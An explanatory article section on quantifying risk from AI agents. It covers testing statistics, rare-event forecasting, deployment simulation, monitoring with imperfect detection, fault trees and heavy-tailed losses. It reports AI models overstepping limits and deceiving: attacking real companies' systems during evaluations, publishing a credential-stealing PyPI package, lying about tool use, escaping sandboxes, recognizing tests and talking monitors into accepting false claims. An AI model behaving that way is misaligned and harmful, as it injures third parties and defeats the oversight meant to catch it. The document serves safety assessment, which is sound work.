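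*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does the same arithmetic for driverless cars. Americans die in crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the cars' fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

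Agents are easier to test than cars because a developer can start thousands of runs at once, so 7,500 runs is practical. But the limits on testing cars still apply to catastrophic failures. Suppose the company wants no more than one expected catastrophic run in ten years of using model B. At 5 million runs a year, that is a rate of 1 in 50 million. The company would need 150 million clean runs, equal to thirty years of real use. It will probably replace model B within a year, and the evidence won't automatically carry over to the next model.

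### Combining tests with earlier evidence

A partial solution is to use evidence from outside the tests, such as the record of earlier versions. Bayesian statistics does this by starting with a *prior*, which specifies how likely each possible failure rate seemed before testing. But nobody can justify that much detail, and when the tests produce few or no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the details of the prior.

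*Conservative Bayesian inference* doesn't require the assessor to specify a full prior, only a limited belief, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is below some level. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) look for the prior that fits this belief but gives the worst result after testing. Any other prior that fits the belief would give a result at least as good.

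Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most *p*₀. The worst prior puts all of that confidence at exactly *p*₀ and the rest at a single higher rate *x*. After *n* clean runs, the expected failure rate is then

$$\frac{\theta\,p_0(1-p_0)^n + (1-\theta)\,x(1-x)^n}{\theta(1-p_0)^n + (1-\theta)(1-x)^n}$$

with *x* chosen to make this as large as possible. That turns out to be a rate of roughly 1/*n*, which is high enough to do damage but low enough to have a good chance of getting through the tests unnoticed.

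Suppose an assessor is 90% sure before testing that no more than one run in a million fails. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the worst-case expected failure rate is about 4.9 in a million, or 49 failures in 10 million real runs. If the assessor is only 50% sure beforehand, the worst case rises to about 290 failures. An assessor who starts from Littlewood and Strigini's position of ignorance would expect about 1,000.

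The method can be as useful as a great deal of testing, but only if the 90% is justified. An assessor can examine the code of a nuclear plant's shutdown software and the process that produced it, but nobody can yet inspect a language model's weights in the same way. A good record from the previous model helps, but a successor can be worse, as Mythos 5 was slightly worse than Mythos Preview.

### Testing the work that the model will do

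All these calculations assume that the test cases are a random sample from the system's *operational profile*, which is software engineers' term for the tasks and conditions a system meets in real use and how often each occurs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 out of 1,000 runs where a customer's instructions contradict each other, and never otherwise. If 1% of real runs have contradictory instructions, the overall rate is 1 in 100,000. A test suite without such instructions will show no failures, however many cases it contains. If every case has them, the measured rate will be 100 times too high.

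Even a perfectly random sample can provide very little information about the rare actions that matter most. In the exposure table for model B, 0.8% of actions are irreversible, such as payments and deletions without a backup. A random test of 1.5 million actions would include about 12,000 of them. If the test finds no misaligned actions, the upper bound on the misalignment rate among irreversible actions is 3 in 12,000, or 1 in 4,000. Model B takes 8 million irreversible actions a year, so as many as 2,000 of them could be misaligned. The upper bound for all of its actions together is also 2,000 a year, so the test can't rule out that every misaligned action is irreversible.

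The company can get a tighter estimate by testing irreversible actions more often. If it tested 1.5 million and found no failures, the bound would fall from 2,000 a year to 16. To get an overall rate, it would test each class of action separately and weight each result by that class's share of real use. Oversampling the dangerous classes doesn't bias the total as long as the weights match real use, but weights measured under model A may be out of date soon after the company adopts model B.

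### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Most tests record only whether the model failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure how likely the model is to fail on each request, which they call the request's *elicitation probability*. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 and complies once, that probability is 0.1%. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test may not include any of them.

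Their forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises as *p* rises. For a wide class of distributions, the score of the riskiest request in *n* then grows in a straight line with the logarithm of *n*:

$$-\ln n = a\,\psi_n + b$$

The method fits a line with parameters *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test, extends it to the size of the deployment, and converts the result back into a probability.

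Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln *p* by two thirds. The riskiest request in 10,000 should then produce the failure about 4.6% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%. The model could easily pass a test of 1,000 requests, answering each once, and still be quite likely to fail on some request in a larger deployment.

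Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. When the requests sought information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, the forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

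The researchers also tried the method on misaligned choices. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as acting as a medical or sales assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When no instructions in the test had made the model prefer the misaligned answer, the method's forecast of how often instructions would do so was off by a factor of about 11 on average. The simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

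This is impressive for a forecast, but a factor of 11 is larger than the difference between models A and B. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what an agent does with real tools. The test and deployment requests came from the same source, so the experiments don't show what happens when the operational profile changes. Fitting a line to ten points makes the forecast sensitive to which requests happened to be in the test.

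Other methods look for rare failures on a single request more efficiently than by sending it millions of times. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses *importance sampling*. Testers sample from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then weight each failure by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. If the altered model fails one time in ten, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to produce those failures, the original's rate is 1 in a million. If the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original is prone to, the estimate will probably be too low.

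Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause the original model partway through its responses, judge from its internal activity which ones are heading toward a failure, and devote more of their samples to continuing those. This avoids training a second model. Either method can show both how a model fails and how often. To estimate a deployment's overall failure rate, though, testers would still have to repeat the procedure on a representative sample of requests.

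Underestimating a failure rate can do more harm than overestimating it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score estimation methods that can penalize underestimates more than overestimates. The score remains usable when a method returns an estimate of exactly zero.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI deals with the operational profile more directly, by testing a new model on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next response. Another model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, the researchers graded real traffic in the same way and compared the rates. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations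 from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026.

When the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had provoked misbehavior before, was right in 7 of 13 (54%). Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the comparison supports testing on ordinary use, not only on hard cases. The median error in the predicted rates was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

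For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also compared their simulation's predictions with a much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of 20 behaviors and had no advantage on average (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, so the simpler forecast was often nearly right. Among the 11 behaviors whose rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was more accurate for 8. For example, it predicted that lying about the use of tools would rise from 65 to 198 per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 207.

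The simulation's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from the previous model would have given 11, about a third of the real rate. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and only a small part to changes in what users asked. They consider this good news because developers can fix an unrealistic simulation more easily than they can predict how people will use a new model.

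Agents are harder to test realistically, because their next step may depend on files, websites and other systems that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original code and to records of earlier tool calls. In a trial using 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, a judge trying to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked that access, the judge chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

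Sample size is still the main constraint on measuring rare behavior. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If each message led to one action, model B's rate of 1 misaligned action in 500,000 would be too low to measure. If each message started a run of 200 actions, about 1 in 2,500 responses would contain a misaligned action, and the method could find them. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

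Finding a *new* kind of failure takes even more data. Williams and colleagues assumed their audit would reliably notice a new behavior only after it had appeared ten times. With about 700,000 samples, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, the lowest rate they could be confident of detecting was 0.00286%. The rule of three would give about 0.0004% for the same number of samples, but it assumes the auditors would recognize a new behavior from a single case.

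Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of mostly short conversations from 2023 and 2024. It predicted many ordinary failures surprisingly well. But for the six kinds of misbehavior most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work, its errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. Old chats are a poor substitute for an agent's operational profile, even when the model tested is the one people are using.

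### Counting failures in live use

After release, the company no longer has to guess the operational profile, because it can monitor real runs. OpenAI reported that a monitor of its internal agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, and none at the highest level, in tens of millions of runs. If the total was 30 million and the monitor missed nothing, the rule of three would put the rate of the most severe incidents below 1 in 10 million runs, which is far better evidence than any of the tests above could provide.

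Monitors do miss things. Let *s* be the share of real failures that the monitor detects. The chance that a run produces a *detected* failure is then *p* × *s*, so a clean record gives

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{s\,n}$$

The bound widens in proportion to the failures that the monitor misses.

| Share of severe failures detected | Upper bound after 30 million runs with no severe alert | Severe failures still possible in the next 30 million runs |
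|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10 million | 3 |
| 50% | 1 in 5 million | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 300 |

A company can estimate *s* by planting known failures in its logs. If the monitor catches 20 out of 20, the company can be 97.5% confident that the monitor detects at least 83% of similar failures. Combining this with a 97.5% bound on detected failures gives an overall 95% bound of about 4.4/*n* instead of 3/*n*. This bound is only modestly looser, but it depends on the planted failures being as hard to spot as the real ones. An agent that conceals its actions may be much harder to catch than the examples people think of, so *s* could be lowest for the failures that matter most.

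The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took this approach when it looked for models cheating on its evaluations. It checked its monitor against cheating that people had identified by hand, and still treated its counts as lower bounds. Detection can also fail because nobody searches the right records. Anthropic at first missed the fourth break-in for this reason, and a better monitor would not have helped.

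The count of 1,000 moderate alerts has to be corrected for false alerts and for real incidents that caused no alert. If 80% of the alerts were genuine and the monitor caught half of all moderate incidents, the true number of incidents would be 1,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1,600. The company can estimate the share of genuine alerts by reviewing a sample of them. To estimate the share of incidents the monitor caught, it also has to review a sample of runs that didn't raise an alert, which takes longer because almost all of them will be harmless.

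Live monitoring also finds failures only after they have happened. It works best for checking the estimate made before release and for providing a starting estimate for the next model. A company can also begin with a small deployment and expand it as runs without failures accumulate, which keeps the number of failures it could have missed small at each stage.

### When a model suspects a test

Every estimate from a test depends on the model behaving the same way in real use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This suspicion may not change behavior, but if a model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, only the remaining 4% of cases provide information about how often it misbehaves.

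In that worst case, 10,000 clean runs contain 400 useful ones. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.75% of runs in which the model is not suspicious, and the number of failures that could still occur in 10 million such runs rises from 3,000 to 75,000. Running more of the same tests would lower the bound very slowly. Halving the share of runs in which the model is suspicious, from 96% to 48%, would provide as much information as doing thirteen times as many runs.

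How much weaker the evidence is depends on how suspicion affects the model's behavior, and little published evidence addresses that. cheema notes that Anthropic's tools connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not estimate whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes as a limitation of its assessment.

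Replaying real conversations makes tests harder for models to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but 99% to 100% of traditional evaluations. Realistic agent tests are harder to build, but OpenAI's simulated coding sessions suggest it is possible.

Awareness of a test can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the hacking test in which Mythos 5 attacked real people's systems. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, which is a reason not to dismiss the behavior as an artifact of the test.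 Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in tests as important evidence even when the model says it believes nothing is real, as it did when it attacked real systems in the original incident.

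## Combining frequency, access and severity

A company that has estimated how often its agents take misaligned actions still has to estimate how many of those actions do damage, and how much. Many do none, because the agent had no access to anything important or because something stopped it. Engineers who assess nuclear plants and spacecraft have the same problem with stuck valves and faulty sensors, most of which never hurt anyone, and they use two kinds of diagram to analyze it.

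### Event trees and fault trees

An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and works forward. If a pipe breaks in a power plant, the first question might be whether the backup pump starts, and the next whether the operators shut the plant down in time. Each question adds a fork, with a probability for each answer. These probabilities are conditional on the earlier answers, so multiplying them along a path gives the chance of the outcome at its end.

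A *fault tree* traces a bad outcome back to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and if they are independent, their probabilities multiply. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and if they are rare, their probabilities roughly add.

*Probabilistic risk assessment* combines event trees and fault trees. The analyst lays out what could happen in an event tree, uses fault trees to estimate the probabilities at its forks, and adds up the expected harm from all the paths. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) note in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that the method became prominent during the Apollo program. Nuclear engineers use it to estimate the probability of sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core.

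The event tree for one action by an AI agent has three forks: whether the action is misaligned, whether a misaligned action has high access, and whether anyone or anything stops a high-access misaligned action before it takes effect. If nothing stops it, the action is an effective incident and the path ends in a loss. The probabilities at the forks are the factors *r*, *a* and *u* in the formula for expected harm, and *L* is the average loss. High-access misaligned actions that something stopped have a separate ending, as near misses. A company should count these too, because it estimates *u* by comparing them with the effective incidents.

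### Completing the example of models A and B

So far, models A and B have differed only in rate and volume, with the same mix of work in the exposure table. Suppose instead that the company kept model A away from most live systems, so only 1% of its actions had high access, and supervised it closely, so only 20% of its high-access misaligned actions got through. Because model B did well in testing, the company gave it high access for 5% of its actions and relaxed supervision, so half of its high-access misaligned actions get through. Each effective incident costs $10,000 under either model. For now, assume that each model misbehaves at the same rate with high access as with low access, so *a* is also 1% for model A and 5% for model B.

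| Per year | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 50 million | 1 billion |
| Misaligned actions | 500 | 2,000 |
| Misaligned actions with high access | 5 | 100 |
| Effective incidents | 1 | 50 |
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $500,000 |

Expected harm rises fifty-fold, although model B's rate of misaligned actions is one-fifth of model A's. Higher volume multiplies the harm by 20, wider access by 5 and weaker oversight by 2.5, for a combined factor of 250. The lower rate reduces this to 50.

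An action by model A has a 1 in 50 million chance of becoming an effective incident, compared with 1 in 20 million for model B. Model B's deployment is therefore 2.5 times as dangerous per action, so volume alone doesn't explain its higher total risk. Model B's per-action alignment score is five times better, but that score covers only the first fork of the tree, which is whether the action is misaligned.

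To bring risk back to model A's level, model B would need a rate 250 times below model A's, or 1 misaligned action in 25 million. By the rule of three, the company would need to observe 75 million actions without misalignment to show that model B had reached this rate. Restoring model A's access and oversight would be quicker, and would cut model B's effective incidents from 50 a year to 4. Model B is still the better model, since model A would cause 250 a year with model B's workload, access and oversight.

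A fault tree can help the company decide how to improve oversight. Suppose that a high-access misaligned action takes effect only if both an automatic check and a person fail to stop it. The check is off for 25% of these actions and misses half of the rest, so it fails 62.5% of the time. Nobody is watching 60% of the time, and a person who is watching misses half of the actions, so human oversight fails 80% of the time. Multiplying the two failure rates gives the 50% in the example. Turning the check on everywhere would alone reduce this to 40%, while having someone watch all the time would alone reduce it to about 31%.

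This calculation assumes that the check and the person fail independently. If the same disguised command tends to get past both, as much as 62.5% could get through. Fault trees are also much less useful for the first fork, whether the model misbehaves at all. As Wisakanto and colleagues point out, engineers can calculate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but they cannot break a neural network into parts in the same way. The network may also fail in ways the diagram omits. Estimates of *r* therefore have to come from tests and monitoring.

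### When misbehavior depends on access

The assumption that a model misbehaves equally often at every level of access is convenient but probably wrong. Let *h* be the share of all actions that have high access, and let *q* be the misaligned-action rate at high access divided by the rate at low access. The share of misaligned actions that have high access is then

$$a = \frac{hq}{1-h+hq}$$

With the overall rates of misaligned actions held fixed, *q* changes the number of effective incidents as follows.

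| Misalignment at high access, compared with low access (*q*) | Model A: effective incidents per year | Model B: effective incidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as common | 0.1 | 5 |
| A fifth as common | 0.2 | 10 |
| Equally common | 1 | 50 |
| Five times as common | 4.8 | 208 |
| Ten times as common | 9.2 | 345 |

The incident counts vary enormously, but if *q* is the same for both models, model B always causes about 40 to 50 times as many incidents as model A. If instead model A were five times more likely to misbehave at high access and model B five times less likely, model B would cause only about twice as many. If the reverse were true, it would cause about a thousand times as many. So a company that knows both models' overall rates exactly could still be very wrong about the change in risk. To match the single incident a year that model A causes in the original example, model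 B would have to misbehave about 50 times less often when it had high access.

*q* could plausibly fall on either side of 1. Developers train models to be careful with destructive commands, and a model may notice that a payment or a live database calls for more caution than a scratch folder. But high-access work tends to be difficult and full of barriers, which gives an agent more reasons to work around them. In Anthropic's Siren test, models left the sandbox more often when their instructions gave them wide powers over the computer. A company should therefore measure the rate at high access directly instead of inferring it from the overall rate.

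### Real access in the 2026 cybersecurity tests

The break-ins that Anthropic found in its own cybersecurity tests show how much can depend on the second fork. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, the test machines could reach the real internet, and neither company had noticed. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were fair targets.

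In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and attacked it in four runs. It took passwords and other credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognized that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

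Claude Mythos 5 came across instructions telling a fictional company's employees to install a software package that didn't exist. It created the package, put malicious code in it and published it on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. To publish it, the model needed an email address, which required a phone number. It tried and failed to find the money for one, then found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The malicious code stole that company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

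An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic later reran the model from points partway through this run and found that it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

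If the network had been sealed, the same conduct would have harmed nobody. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so the damage depended much more on the open connection than on hacking skill. An exposure table for these tests would have listed access as low, because both companies believed the models had no way out. A company should therefore test what its agents can reach rather than infer it from the system's design.

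Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed about where they were, but it changed its view after a longer investigation. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly behaved as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which models interpret evidence in whatever way lets them continue.

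On the event tree, these explanations are compatible, because the harm required both misbehaving models and an open network. But the network was easier to fix. In a replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is an improvement, but a sealed network would have protected outsiders from all three models.

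At the third fork, nothing stopped the models, because they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models and nobody was monitoring the tests live. Anthropic later checked which of its safeguards would have worked on the three main incidents. The cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the automatic check in Claude Code would have blocked two. A newer monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Two safeguards that both rely on the model's account of its situation would therefore fail together more often than a fault tree with independent branches predicts.

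### What incident catalogues add

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR began the catalogue for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses the risks from agents that AI companies use internally. The catalogue contained 44 incidents in June 2026. METR scores each incident for *overreach* (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and *deception* (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions).

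Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers run from staying within the bounds of the task, through getting around routine security or monitoring, to resisting people actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then scores each incident within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

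Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all the incidents if companies applied it. This is useful evidence about *u*, but an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue.

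Neither axis measures loss. An agent could go far beyond its task and hide it well without harming anyone, while a simple unauthorized deletion could ruin a business. The catalogue also can't show how often incidents occur. METR chose 18 of the incidents from its own capability tests because they looked interesting, out of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, including 13 from the system card for Mythos Preview. The 13 reflect how much Anthropic published as well as how the model behaved. Companies supplied the remaining two anonymously.

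Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is closer to an event tree. For each incident, it records which systems the agent could reach, whether any safeguard was in place and worked, and whether anyone outside a test suffered harm. But it includes only events that somebody disclosed. Companies have little reason to announce an attempt that a safeguard blocked, so dividing the failures by all the recorded cases would probably overestimate *u*. A company would get a better estimate by recording the same details for every misaligned action it finds in its own logs.

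### Why the average loss is not enough

PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour. If the package had stayed online for a month, or a bank had installed it, the loss could have been much larger, even if the model had acted in the same way. Losses from agent incidents therefore probably vary a great deal, and the $10,000 in the example is best understood as an average of many small losses and a few huge ones. Suppose the losses fall into four *severity classes* that still average $10,000.

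| Loss | Share of effective incidents | Contribution to the average | Model A: incidents per year | Model B: incidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 90% | $900 | 0.9 | 45 |
| $10,000 | 9% | $900 | 0.09 | 4.5 |
| $100,000 | 0.9% | $900 | 0.009 | 0.45 |
| $7.3 million | 0.1% | $7,300 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The expected losses are still $10,000 a year for model A and $500,000 for model B. But 73% of each total comes from the largest class of loss, which should occur once in 20 years with model B and once in 1,000 years with model A. In about 95% of years, model B will cause no loss of that size, and the expected total for such a year is $135,000. If the company estimated its average loss per incident from one of those years, it would get about $2,700, roughly a quarter of the true figure.

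A distribution like this is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that rare, very large losses account for much of the total. In the first three rows, the frequency falls tenfold each time the loss grows tenfold, so each row adds the same $900 to the average. If this pattern continued forever, the average would be infinite. In practice, losses have an upper limit, so the average is finite, but it still depends on the rare, very large losses, about which the company has the least data.

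Even a correct average loss can hide the risk of bankruptcy, which matters most to the company. If it has $5 million in reserve, it could pay $500,000 a year for some time, but a single loss of $7.3 million would bankrupt it. The chance of at least one such loss in ten years is about 1% with model A and 39% with model B. If every incident cost exactly $10,000, the expected loss would be the same, but no single incident could bankrupt the company.

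An *exceedance curve* shows the whole range of losses. For each size of loss, it gives the frequency of losses at least that large.

| Loss of at least | Model A: times per year | Model B: times per year | Model B: about once every |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 | 50 | Week |
| $10,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 weeks |
| $100,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2 years |
| $7.3 million | 0.001 | 0.05 | 20 years |

When the harm is deaths, engineers call the exceedance curve an *F–N curve*, because it plots the frequency *F* of accidents that kill *N* or more people. Both axes usually have logarithmic scales, so that common small accidents and rare disasters fit on one chart. Some regulators draw a limit line that the curve has to stay below. On linear scales, the area under an exceedance curve equals the expected loss per year, so a report that gives the curve also gives the average.

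Model B's curve has the same shape as model A's but is fifty times higher, because both models have the same mix of losses in this example. In a real deployment, wider access would probably raise the frequency of large losses the most, since an agent that can make payments or change live systems can cause kinds of damage that an agent without that access cannot.

Safeguards also affect different parts of the curve. Halving model B's rate of misaligned actions would halve every frequency in the table and reduce the expected loss to $250,000 a year. If the company instead limited payments and kept better backups, so that no incident could cost more than $100,000, there would still be 50 incidents a year, but the expected loss would fall to $140,000. A per-action alignment score would improve only in the first case, even though the second reduces the expected loss more.

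### Published schemes for scoring risk

Companies don't have to build these calculations from nothing. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a formula for the expected loss from one decision by an AI system:

$$P(F) \times P(H \mid F, A) \times E[S \mid H]$$

The expected loss is the probability of a failure *F*, times the probability that the failure leads to harm *H* at a level of automation *A*, times the average severity *S* of the harm. The middle term corresponds to *a* × *u*. In an invented example, a bank's AI makes 1,000 credit decisions a month, 3% of them fail, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. If 85% of the failures cause harm, the expected loss is about $1.3 million a month. If human reviewers catch 85% of the failures, the loss falls to $225,000, which easily justifies spending $100,000 a month on the reviewers.

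Separating model failures from oversight failures is useful, but the formula assumes that the failure rate doesn't depend on the level of automation. This would be false if, for example, a company automates a task only after seeing that the model rarely fails at it. Srivastava and Sah discuss ways the assumption could be wrong and leave testing the framework to future work.

Their one real case has a more basic problem, which is that the probability of a failure can't be estimated from a single loss. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after it installed faulty software. Srivastava and Sah enter this loss in the formula as the *expected* loss, along with a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure would cause harm, and calculate that the installation had about a 98% chance of failing. But an installation with a 1% chance of failing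 could have caused the same loss when it failed.

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores each action before an agent takes it. A language model rates the action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as consent, privacy and reversibility, and the system converts the weighted average to a score out of 100. Under the sample thresholds, actions below 30 go ahead automatically, those between 30 and 60 trigger safeguards, and those above 60 go to a human. In the one sample case, an agent about to submit personal data to an untrusted website scores 58, so it stops to confirm the user's email address and identity.

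Averaging can hide a serious danger. Suppose an action scores 1 for irreversibility and 0.1 on each of four other dimensions, all with equal weights. The overall score is 28, so the agent would go ahead with something that nobody could undo. AURA also calculates how unevenly the risk is spread and recommends reviewing outliers, which would catch this case, but the sample thresholds don't use that measure. The scores are neither probabilities nor losses, so adding them up over a billion actions would not give the expected harm. AURA might instead be a way to lower *u*, but Satta Chiris and Mishra don't report whether its scores predict which actions cause harm.

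Wisakanto and colleagues use a broader framework, in which assessors write down how a feature of an AI system could lead to harm, estimate the probability of each step and document their evidence. For example, finding that testers got past a safety filter 30% of the time can support the estimate for one step. The assessors then choose one of six severity levels, from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic", and one of nine likelihood levels, most of which cover a factor of ten. A table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9.

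Recording assumptions step by step makes them easier for others to challenge, and wide bands reflect the uncertainty about events that have never happened better than precise guesses do. But the scale is too coarse to compare models like A and B. Its lowest severity level starts at one death or $10 million in damage, so every loss in the example falls below it. The headline result is also the highest risk level of any scenario rather than a total. This prevents mild scenarios from diluting a severe one, but fifty scenarios at level 5 produce the same headline result as one.

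The table of risk levels is a *risk matrix*, a common tool that Cox (2008) criticized on mathematical grounds in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two. Cox found that when the more severe hazards are also the rarer ones, as is to be expected with heavy-tailed losses, a matrix can be "worse than useless" and lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a US military standard ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

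The same reversal can happen in the table that Wisakanto and colleagues use. A 10% chance of 40,000 deaths is at risk level 8, while a 1 in 11,000 chance of 500 million deaths is at level 7. The expected number of deaths is 4,000 in the first case and about 45,000 in the second. An assessor might reasonably give extra weight to the worst catastrophes, but the table gives the worse catastrophe the lower rating even though its expected death toll is also higher.

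Multiplying scores causes similar errors. Suppose a company scores frequency from 1 (once in 100 years) to 5 (100 times a year) and severity from 1 ($1,000) to 5 ($10 million), where each step is a factor of ten. It multiplies the two scores to rank its risks.

| Frequency (score) | Loss (score) | Product of scores | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years (2) | $100,000 (3) | 6 | $10,000 |
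| Once in 100 years (1) | $10 million (5) | 5 | $100,000 |
| Once a year (3) | $100,000 (3) | 9 | $100,000 |
| 100 times a year (5) | $1,000 (1) | 5 | $100,000 |

The first risk has the smallest expected loss by a factor of ten, but multiplying the scores ranks it above two of the others. Each score is a logarithm, and multiplying two quantities corresponds to adding their logarithms. Adding the scores gives the right order, with 5 for the first risk and 6 for the other three. This works only if every step on both scales represents the same factor. If the steps are uneven, or mean only "low", "medium" and "high", the company should replace each score with a range of frequencies or dollars and multiply those.

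## Allowing for failures shared by many copies of a model

The calculations so far have mostly treated incidents as separate events. But a company with a thousand agents usually runs a thousand copies of one model. The copies have the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds). They usually have the same standing instructions and tools, and they all change at once when the company installs an update, so whatever makes one copy fail may make many fail on the same day.

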